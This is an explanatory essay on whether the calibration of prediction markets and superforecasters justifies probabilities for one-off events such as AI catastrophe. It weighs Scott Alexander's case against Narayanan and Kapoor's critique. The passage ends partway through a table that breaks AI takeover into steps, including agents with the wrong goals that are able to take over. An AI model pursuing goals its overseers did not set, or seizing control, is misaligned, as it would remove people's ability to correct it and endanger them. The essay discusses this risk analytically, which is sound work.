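# Does the success of prediction markets justify trusting probabilities for one-off events such as AI catastrophe?

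## Market prices, calibration and the probability of a single event

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The event may be an election result, next month's inflation figure or a football score. Because the payout is fixed, the price of a contract behaves much like a probability, and news organisations now report these prices as the chance that the event will happen. Many of these events are one-off. For example, nobody can rerun the 2024 US presidential election under the same conditions to see how often each candidate wins.

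Market prices have matched outcomes well enough that some writers think a number can sensibly describe the chance of an AI catastrophe, as it can the chance of an election result. An AI catastrophe here means that AI kills a large share of humanity or all of it. Critics reply that success on questions with known answers is weak evidence that we can forecast a disaster that has never happened and might leave nobody to check the forecast. The argument depends on how to get a probability from a price and how to judge whether a probability is good.

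### From a price to a probability

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024. Suppose a contract at that price pays $1 if Donald Trump wins. A trader who puts Trump's chance at 70% expects it to pay 70 cents on average (0.70 × $1 + 0.30 × $0), so she buys at 62 cents and expects to gain 8 cents per contract. Another trader, who puts the chance at 55%, buys the opposite contract, which costs 38 cents and pays $1 if Trump loses, and expects to gain 7 cents. Her buying pushes the price up and his pushes it down. Anyone who thinks 62% is wrong has a reason to trade until the price moves, which is why people read 62 cents as 62%.

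On a real exchange, prices give a small range for the probability rather than a single number. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of the US exchange Kalshi, describes a market on American inflation six days before the official figure came out. A Yes contract on monthly inflation above 0.3% cost 32 cents. The matching No contract cost 72 cents because the best bid for Yes was 28 cents. The pair therefore cost $1.04, although exactly one of them would pay $1. Strictly, the prices implied a chance between 28% and 32%, and Kalshi's site showed the price of the last trade, 28%. At the time, Kalshi also charged whoever accepted an offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, or about one and a half cents on a 32-cent contract.

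A market price may not match the traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that if traders care only about expected profit and stake their whole budgets, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At 62 cents, that range runs from about 38% to 86%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is the extreme case. In their models, traders who are wary of losing everything on one bet keep the price close to the average belief, typically within a percentage point when opinions span about ten points. According to *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a price can predict well whether or not it equals anybody's average belief. That seems right, but it means that theory alone cannot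 establish whether the 62% is reliable, and prices have to be compared with outcomes.

### Calibration, discrimination and two ways of keeping score

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 62% of all events given a 62% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, 8 of which happen.

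| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcomes | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% for all 20 events | 8 of 20 happen | Good | None |
| Ben | 70% for ten events | 7 of 10 happen | Good | Good |
| | 10% for the other ten | 1 of 10 happens | | |
| Carla | 99% for Ben's first ten | 7 of 10 happen | Poor | Good |
| | 1% for the other ten | 1 of 10 happens | | |

Anna always forecasts the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Carla sorts the events exactly as well as Ben does, but the events she gives a 99% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

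Forecasters use scoring rules to reward both qualities at once. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Trump won in 2024, so a 62% forecast that he would win scored (1 − 0.62)² = 0.144. Had he lost, it would have scored (0 − 0.62)² = 0.384. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

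The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.62 = −0.48 after the win and would have scored ln 0.38 = −0.97 after a loss. Scores closer to zero are better.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q.

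The rules penalise confident mistakes differently. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the Brier score punishes a wrong forecast of 99.999% barely more than a wrong forecast of 97%. The two Brier scores are indeed close, at 1.00 and 0.94, while the logarithmic scores are −11.5 and −3.5. Of the three imaginary forecasters, Ben comes first on both rules, averaging 0.15 on the Brier score and −0.47 on the logarithmic score. But Carla does better than Anna on the Brier score (0.20 against 0.24) and much worse on the logarithmic score (−0.93 against −0.67). This difference hardly matters for elections, but it matters more for rare disasters, where people often disagree about whether a chance is small or a thousand times smaller.

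### What the probability of a single event could mean

On one reading, a probability is a frequency. A one-in-six chance of a die landing on four means that, in a long run of throws under the same conditions, about a sixth will be fours. This reading works well for dice, and nearly as well for house fires, since an insurer sees thousands of similar houses every year.

Defining probability as the frequency of an outcome over many cases works badly for the 2024 election, which happened once. One can compare it with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but there are too many candidates. The 59 earlier US presidential elections form one class, the few in which a former president tried to return to office form another, and the two may give different frequencies. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe because there are no past cases, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left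 to record it. Some philosophers conclude that such an event has no probability at all, or at least no single one.

The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. A convenient measure of it is the price at which the person would be equally happy to buy or sell the contract. The event does not have to be repeatable, so a person can have a degree of belief about an election, a catastrophe, or whether a letter posted yesterday has arrived.

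A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other. Someone who pays 62 cents for a contract on Trump winning and 50 cents for a contract on Trump not winning spends $1.12 on a pair that will pay exactly $1, and loses 12 cents whoever wins. Avoiding such sure losses requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and similar arguments yield the other ordinary rules of probability. But someone who says 3% and 97% obeys these rules just as well as someone who says 62% and 38%, so consistency isn't enough to make a set of beliefs right.

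Calibration uses a frequency that describes a set of forecasts rather than a single event, so no event has to repeat. The 2024 election will not recur, but one can collect every 62% forecast from a market or a person, about elections, court rulings, interest rates and anything else, and count how many of those events happened.

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast was well calibrated. IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* reports that before the polls closed in the November 2026 midterm elections, the two largest exchanges each gave the Democrats about a 75% chance of winning the Senate. The Democrats won it, but that result is also consistent with a probability of 55%, and a forecast of 95% would have earned a better score. Only the results of many 75% forecasts can show whether 75% was about right. Anyone who trusts the next forecast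 because of that record is assuming that the new question resembles the earlier ones. That assumption looks safe for another Senate race, but whether it holds for AI catastrophe is a large part of what people disagree about.

### Who makes the forecasts

Most prediction-market trading takes place on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi has held a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, since November 2020. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, takes traders from around the world and opened a regulated American arm in late 2025. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) puts their combined volume at $53 billion in July 2026 and $47 billion in August, up from $0.8 billion in July 2024. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimate that industry-wide volume was roughly $300 billion from January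 to August 2026, up from about $50 billion in all of 2025, as reported in The Block's *Bernstein sees annual prediction market volumes hitting $10 trillion by 2035* (2026).

Little of this money is bet on questions that interest people worried about catastrophes. By Pew's monthly figures, sport made up about four-fifths of the July trading and politics less than 2%. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found only dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a given date.

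Elections still supply most of the famous examples. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms and $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. The midterm figure is the contracts' face value, according to the local news report *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026), so a contract bought for 5 cents counts as a full dollar and people risked less than the total. Calibration depends more on the number of questions than on the amount traded, and the number of questions has grown. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* gives 34,000 midterm contracts on the two exchanges, against 2,300 election contracts in 2024. Many of the midterm contracts concern the same night and the same national mood, so they provide far fewer than 34,000 independent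 tests.

Other forecasters work without a market. On Metaculus, an online platform, people state probabilities directly without staking money, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. At one earlier count it had hosted 10,357 questions, of which 5,463 had resolved, meaning that the outcome was known and the forecasts could be scored. Superforecasters are people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions resolving within about a year. Their best-known employer is the company Good Judgment. Its *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026* describes the forecasts it contributed to The Economist's guide to the coming year, on such matters as the balance of power after the midterms and whether two Starship spacecraft would transfer fuel in orbit. Such questions resolve soon, so they keep adding to the forecasting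 record.

### A modest claim and a strong claim

People who say that prediction markets vindicate probabilities for AI catastrophe may be making a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim is that people can give a one-off event such as AI catastrophe a meaningful and useful subjective probability. The strong claim is that existing estimates of that probability are accurate enough to guide decisions.

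If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, the degree-of-belief reading gives that number a clear meaning, even if no exchange could ever settle the bet. She thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of 100, and less likely than drawing any one of ten particular balls. Other people can say how far their estimates differ from hers, ask what evidence would change her mind, and notice if her 5% conflicts with something else she believes. Election markets lend the modest claim some support, since they show that probabilities for unrepeatable events can be informative.

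The strong claim needs evidence that when the people who produce these estimates say 5%, events of that kind happen about 5% of the time, or at least that their errors are too small to change what a government or company should do. If one person says 5% and another says 0.05%, both numbers are meaningful and both people may be consistent, but a policy that is worth its cost at 5% could be a waste of money at 0.05%. The modest claim can be true of both estimates, but they can't both be accurate given the same evidence, and neither person's consistency helps anyone choose between them.

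So a reader can accept the modest claim and reject the strong one without contradiction. The dispute is over whether a track record on elections, inflation figures and football matches justifies moving from the modest claim to the strong one.

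## The case that forecasting success supports probabilities for AI catastrophe

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued several times that people can put probabilities on events that never repeat, including an AI catastrophe. In his essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he groups three questions together: whether Joe Biden will win the 2024 election, whether people will land on Mars before 2050, and whether AI will destroy humanity this century. He is responding to critics who accept only probabilities that someone could check by counting repeated trials. A 45% chance of a Mars landing seems made up to them, and a number as precise as 45.11782% seems absurd.

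Alexander first points out that people already talk about degrees of likelihood. People accept it when an engineer says that a Mars landing by 2050 is very unlikely. But the same phrase also applies to a landing on Pluto by 2050, and to a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need entirely new physics. A space agency may want one plan if the chance of reaching Mars is 5% and another if it is 25%, and a percentage is the easiest way to tell the agency which it is.

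Vague words have also misled decision-makers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Ten years earlier, US analysts under Sherman Kent had reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When Kent asked his team what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner tell that story in *Superforecasting*, excerpted in Alexander's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

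### The argument in four steps

Alexander doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every question that forecasters answer is about a one-off event.
2. Good forecasters' numbers on these questions are calibrated, agree with the numbers of other good forecasters, move sensibly with the news and improve decisions.
3. A number that does all this deserves the name "the chance of the event".
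4. No sharp line separates an impeachment from a Mars landing or an AI catastrophe.

He concludes that it makes sense to speak of the chance of an AI catastrophe too.

The first premise is hard to deny. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that unique events have probabilities, but as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note, others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as unique depends on the choice of reference class. Forecasting tournaments certainly include questions about one-off events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament in which forecasters predicted whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

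Some people were much better than others at the 199 questions in that tournament. In its second year, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in the first week of a question, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46. (The tournament's Brier scores are twice those defined above, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would earn 0.5.) The researchers had picked these superforecasters from the top 2% of the first year, and they kept their lead in the second, which is hard to explain by luck. If probabilities for unique events were meaningless, nobody could have been skilled at estimating them.

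### What is special about 17%

Alexander illustrates the second premise with Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who enter competitions and do consulting work. Suppose a client asks whether Congress will impeach Biden, and the team answers 17%. According to Alexander, 17% has properties that 38% or 99.9999% lacks. Events the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets and other superforecasters would independently arrive at a similar number. The team's estimate rises and falls with the likelihood of impeachment, by amounts that most people find reasonable. Someone whose work depends on the answer will do better by using the team's estimate.

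His example of such a person is an oil trader who expects an impeachment to move oil prices. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an impeachment would cost her firm $10 million and she can insure against the loss for $2 million. At Samotsvety's probability of 17%, the insurance is worth $1.7 million, so she turns it down. A rival who always adds five points to Samotsvety's number gets 22%, thinks the insurance is worth $2.2 million, and buys it. If the team is calibrated, he overpays by $300,000 on average, or $30 million over a hundred decisions like this one. A third trader, who picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, buys the overpriced insurance about four times out of five.

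Samotsvety has a strong published record. Its *Team achievements* lists first place in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition now called INFER. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, and the runner-up's was −0.889 (lower is better). Twelve members also give their Brier scores on a public forecasting site, which range from 63% to 82% of the median. But results like these show that the team beats other forecasters, not that its 17% forecasts come true 17% of the time. In the earlier example, Carla had a better Brier score than Anna even though Anna was perfectly calibrated. Alexander's claim about calibration is plausible for forecasters this good, but rankings support it only indirectly.

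Beating a random number is also a weak test, because almost any informed guess would pass it. People who argue about AI catastrophe are choosing between informed guesses, such as 5% and 0.05%, and knowing that both are better than a random number doesn't help them choose.

The third premise concerns the metaphysical objection that a single event has no probability. A critic might grant that 17% behaves in every way like the chance of an impeachment, but still insist that it isn't really the chance. Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead. His shmrobability is 17% for the impeachment, 66% for humans landing on Mars before 2050, and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He says people should treat all three exactly like probabilities, so the objection changes only what the numbers are called and gives no reason to act differently.

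This seems a good reply for the 17%, because the critic has already agreed that the number has all the useful properties. It is weaker for the other two numbers. The 20% for AI is also called a probability, but Alexander hasn't shown that it has the same properties as the 17%, and an oil trader would care about those properties.

### Whether the last digit carries information

Alexander defends precise probabilities against critics who accept only rough ones. He says that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% than to 20% of the time. The best evidence on this comes from Friedman and colleagues, who used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, and which competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions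 included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

The researchers made the forecasts less precise and measured how much less accurate they became. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three ranges, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. Two ranges correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the verbal scales that American intelligence agencies use. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median across questions in brackets.

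| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and it hurt the best forecasters most. But the huge percentages for superforecasters can mislead, because a very good score can get many times worse and still be good. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it into three ranges turns it into 16.7%, which scores 0.028, about 70 times worse but still good. The loss was also much smaller with the seven unequal ranges that US intelligence guidelines adopted in 2015, which are narrower at the ends of the scale. Rounding to those ranges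 worsened superforecasters' scores by 6.1% on average and the scores of forecasters as a whole by 0.7%.

These results clearly favour numbers over vague words, but they give less support to the idea that every percentage point counts. In the study's test, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, so each level was about nine points wide, three times the gap between 17% and 20%. The test was deliberately cautious and could easily have missed finer distinctions. Tetlock and Gardner go further in their book, reporting that superforecasters lost accuracy even when a researcher rounded their forecasts to the nearest five points. Alexander wrote in his notes on the book that he had trouble believing this, although he stated a similar finding without reservation in his 2024 essay.

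For AI catastrophe, the most relevant results are those for small probabilities. Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy most when their forecasts were below about 15% or above about 85%. Rounding to seven equal ranges made their scores on those forecasts 85.8% worse on average, compared with 1.8% for forecasts near the middle. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision helped especially with very rare events. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the average logarithmic score. So most people's fine distinctions among small chances added little or no accuracy. And since the tournament accepted only whole percentage points, it can't show whether anyone can tell a chance of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

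### Equal probabilities, unequal knowledge

Alexander argues that you can give a probability for something you know very little about, although many people feel that nobody knows enough about AI to do so. He gives the example of three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but you don't know towards which side. The third could actually be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and someone has divided its outcomes into two groups and arbitrarily called one "heads". The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, even though you know a great deal about the first process and almost nothing about the third. The 50% describes how likely heads is compared with tails, and people who want to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

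The difference in knowledge affects how you should respond to new evidence. Suppose the biased coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Your probability that the next toss will be heads should rise from 50% to 62.5% after one head, and to 70% after two. For a coin you know is fair, it should stay at 50% however many heads you see. Two people who give the same probability now can therefore give very different ones after new evidence arrives.

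This answers the complaint as it applies to the modest claim. Someone can coherently say 20% and add that a month's reading might move her to 5% or 40%. But anyone who wants to base a policy on the 20% also needs to know that her estimate might move that much.

Alexander thinks an expert's probability can carry weight even when it is quoted without the arguments behind it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at 20%, and Alexander compares quoting this figure to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. He is right that both statements refer the listener to a body of reasoning they can read. But how much Bengio's figure should move the listener depends on how reliable experts are on the question, and the comparison with climatology assumes a lot about that reliability. Bengio's 20% also doesn't confirm Alexander's own 20%, because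 Alexander's estimate is for the death of all humans before 2100, and a global catastrophe could leave most people alive.

### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander also says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. This doesn't follow from the third coin. Suppose the unknown process produces an outcome in the first group with probability x, and whoever named the groups was equally likely to call either one "heads". The probability of heads is then ½x + ½(1 − x), which is ½ whatever x is. This result depends on knowing that the names were arbitrary. "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world" aren't arbitrary names, and nobody could have swapped them.

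Without that symmetry, the answer depends on how one divides up the future. Splitting the probability equally between destruction and survival gives destruction one half. But one could also list three outcomes: AI kills everyone, leaves people alive but worse off, or leaves people alive and no worse off. Destruction then gets one third. Dividing survival into nine kinds would lower it to one tenth. The probability changes even though the person has learned nothing about AI, and in total ignorance she has no reason to prefer one list to another.

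Saying 50% to every such question also leads to contradictions. At most one of AI, an engineered virus and nuclear war can be the first thing to kill everyone, yet giving each a 50% chance adds up to 150%. Philosophers' Dutch book arguments show that someone who bets according to such inconsistent probabilities can be guaranteed to lose money. Similarly, someone equally ignorant about the next ten years and the next hundred would give destruction a 50% chance in both periods, which implies that the last ninety years carry no risk.

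*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on a discussion site, argues that someone who doesn't know a probability can't rule out either one in 100 or one in 1,000,000. If she plugs in a convenient middle value, everything she calculates from it may have a very large error.

Alexander's argument doesn't need the 50% claim. He says that nobody is really in this state. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, so their starting estimate should be low. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting past technologies isn't enough to settle the estimate. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an earlier reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Few people would be reassured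 that things that kill all of humanity have a very low base rate.

All this is sensible, and it means the estimate depends on judgement from the start. Somebody has to decide how far AI resembles other inventions and how far it resembles the starship. Two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred because of that decision alone, before either had looked at any detailed argument about AI.

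### What the strong claim needs

The first and third premises are about whether it makes sense to give a probability for a one-off event. If they are true, the fourth extends them to AI, and the modest claim looks secure. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think existing estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, accept the modest claim. Only the second premise is about accuracy, and the evidence for it comes from questions that have already resolved.

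The fourth premise can't establish that forecasts about AI are similarly accurate. No sharp line separates a weather forecast for tomorrow from one for the same date next year, and both mean the same kind of thing. But accuracy declines gradually as forecasts look further ahead. Tomorrow's forecast is very good, while next year's can hardly improve on the seasonal average.

Alexander accepts something close to this. He says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment, which people hold more lightly than a forecast of rain tomorrow. He thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He seems right about that, but it doesn't settle how far anyone should rely on the number. He advises treating the 20% for AI exactly like a probability. This is harmless if it means comparing the 20% with other people's numbers, but spending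 money based on it, as the oil trader would with the 17%, depends on the strong claim.

To reach the strong claim, the argument needs a fifth premise, that the forecasters' method works as well on AI catastrophe as on the questions in their record. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, describes what would justify this premise. Forecasters would have to be calibrated on near-term questions. We would have to understand how they manage it, in particular how their thinking tracks the forces that drive near-term events. We would also need reason to believe that similar forces drive events much further off. For example, we expect rain to wet the pavement next year both because we have seen it happen many times and because we know how rain wets pavements.

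The essay's author is happy to use forecasts of wars between countries, because what has driven leaders to war before will probably do so again. The author calls it "a hope" that forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons and new kinds of question.

The tournament questions did differ from the AI question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. In the precision study, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how precision affects accuracy over several years.

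Success in forecasting foreign policy is one reason for optimism about other fields. Foreign policy is unusually hard to forecast because it has many interacting causes and little good data, so if careful people can give useful probabilities there, doctors and climate scientists should be able to as well. But this argument works only for subjects that are easier than foreign policy. It supports probabilities in medicine, where doctors can learn from thousands of past patients, but not for AI catastrophe, which has no past cases.

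The Violet Hour essay also raises some doubt about the modest claim that the probability is useful as well as meaningful. It describes someone sitting down at a poker table without knowing the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is. She could assign probabilities to whatever she thinks might happen next, but she would do better to ask how the game works. If AI is like this, arguing over 5% and 20% may distract people from a deeper disagreement about which outcomes are possible and what would cause them. This seems a fair warning about how to use the numbers, but they can still be useful, because people often discover that deeper disagreement by learning that one of them says 5% and another 0.05%.

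People can already check forecasts of AI catastrophe for two of the four properties that made 17% special, namely whether good forecasters agree with one another and whether their estimates move sensibly with the news. But forecasters can agree closely, respond to every development, and still all be wrong by a factor of ten. The oil trader pays for the other two properties, calibration and better decisions over the long run, which can be checked only against outcomes.

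## The case that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody has good grounds for the fifth premise. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept the modest claim and don't mind people forecasting AI catastrophe for research or private decisions. They object to governments using these forecasts to justify costly policies, especially restrictions on AI development. They call their argument empirical and accept that better evidence could one day change its conclusion.

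They mainly discuss estimates of human extinction from AI, the worst kind of AI catastrophe. They think such an estimate shouldn't be trusted just because someone states it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They think a forecaster can answer a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record on other questions.

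### Car accidents, Greece and AI

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the reference class by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data they use, so one insurer might say 5% and another 6%, a difference small enough for both to stay in business.

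Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics. In 2015 Greece seemed close to leaving the euro, which no country had done before. Tetlock argued that a Greek exit still belonged to several familiar classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. The frequencies may well differ between these classes, but each class contains real cases that share some causes with a Greek exit.

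To estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, upheavals like the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or to lose control of it. A reader of AI as Normal Technology proposed another class, meetings between unequal societies such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. This seems more relevant, but only to what happens once AI is much more powerful than people and acts separately from them, and most of the disagreement is about whether that will happen.

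Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI differs from car accidents only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Their objection must therefore be that the choice of class changes the estimate of AI catastrophe too much, not just that a correct class is missing. The choice changes the estimate for the driver by a fifth, but it could easily change the estimate for AI by a factor of a hundred, and there are no accident records for AI to show which class predicts best.

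### Why asteroids are easier

A good theory can provide a probability when there are no past cases to rely on. In poker, the rules and the deck are enough to calculate the odds of a hand. Asteroids are a more useful comparison because scientists can estimate the chance of a global catastrophe that nobody has witnessed.

Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts from space, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Then they use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide. They estimate the risk of such a catastrophe from the frequency of impacts at least that large.

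The same method can fail badly elsewhere. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies it to terrorism. Researchers had compiled a list of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending this pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

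titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover death tolls that differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the line has to continue for another factor of ten million. If it curved slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower or more. The slope also changed a good deal during the 50 years. Physics gives some reason to expect the asteroid relationship to hold at larger sizes, but terrorism depends on weapons and societies that keep changing.

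Data of this kind is even scarcer for AI. titotal points out that a trend in deaths from today's AI would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about. Some researchers have taken a more theoretical approach, using comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much shakier than those behind asteroid estimates, and add that the calculation doesn't address loss of control.

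Asteroid estimates also leave out what people would do, which is the hardest part to estimate. titotal notes that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that humanity would deflect a large asteroid. A commenter on the 2024 essay explains that the danger from asteroids exists whether or not people act, so scientists can sensibly use the chance of an impact with no intervention as a baseline. AI has no similar baseline, because people create the danger, and the companies that make AI more capable also try to make it controllable. A plain 5% for AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, so a government can't use it to judge how dangerous it would be to do nothing.

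### The election forecaster and the aliens

A forecaster with no suitable past cases and no theory can still ask people to trust her judgement because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't make anyone expect aliens, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't extend to alien landings. They think human extinction caused by AI is just as unlike the events that forecasters have a record of predicting.

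The example oversimplifies the problem. Almost everyone already has strong reasons to doubt that aliens are about to land, and this forecaster offers no argument. If she predicted a coup instead, her election record would count for something. AI catastrophe seems to lie somewhere between these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if any of the estimates deserve weight, trained forecasters' deserve more than AI experts', which gives some credit to a record on other subjects. The example also counts equally against low estimates, because an election forecaster who puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.01% has no more authority than one who puts it at 10%.

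In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor base a better argument on the forecasters' written explanations, which they found mostly contained speculation instead of quantitative models. One explanation was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Training in how to weigh evidence helps only if forecasters have useful evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that an ordinary track record would hardly ever reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

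Even with a better model, forecasters would still have to judge how likely the model is to be wrong, because they can't calculate that from the model itself.

### How estimates come to differ by factors of thousands

titotal asks readers to guess the population of Tanzania without looking it up. Someone who has no idea can still be sure that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. The probability of extinction has no such natural limits, apart from 0 and 1. A person can be wrong by a factor of a million without the number looking absurd.

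Estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, asked 912 college graduates from the US and elsewhere for the probability, as a percentage, that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning kills a given person, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

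titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay close to numbers they have just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down, or percentages may have pulled the earlier ones up, since people rarely use percentages below 1%. Either way, at least one of the medians must be wildly wrong. The respondents were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how much a superforecaster's answer would change.

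Breaking a forecast into steps can help, but it also introduces errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had to get through six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives one stage may well be stronger at the next.

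A commenter on AI as Normal Technology estimated the chance of an AI takeover this century by breaking it into steps. The table shows the commenter's figures between two invented sets of alternatives. Each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Optimistic | Commenter | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build human-level AI | 95% | 95% | 95% |
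| They build powerful AI agents before it is easy to give them the right goals | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Some of these agents have the wrong goals | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Such agents are able to take over | 30% | 50% | 70% |
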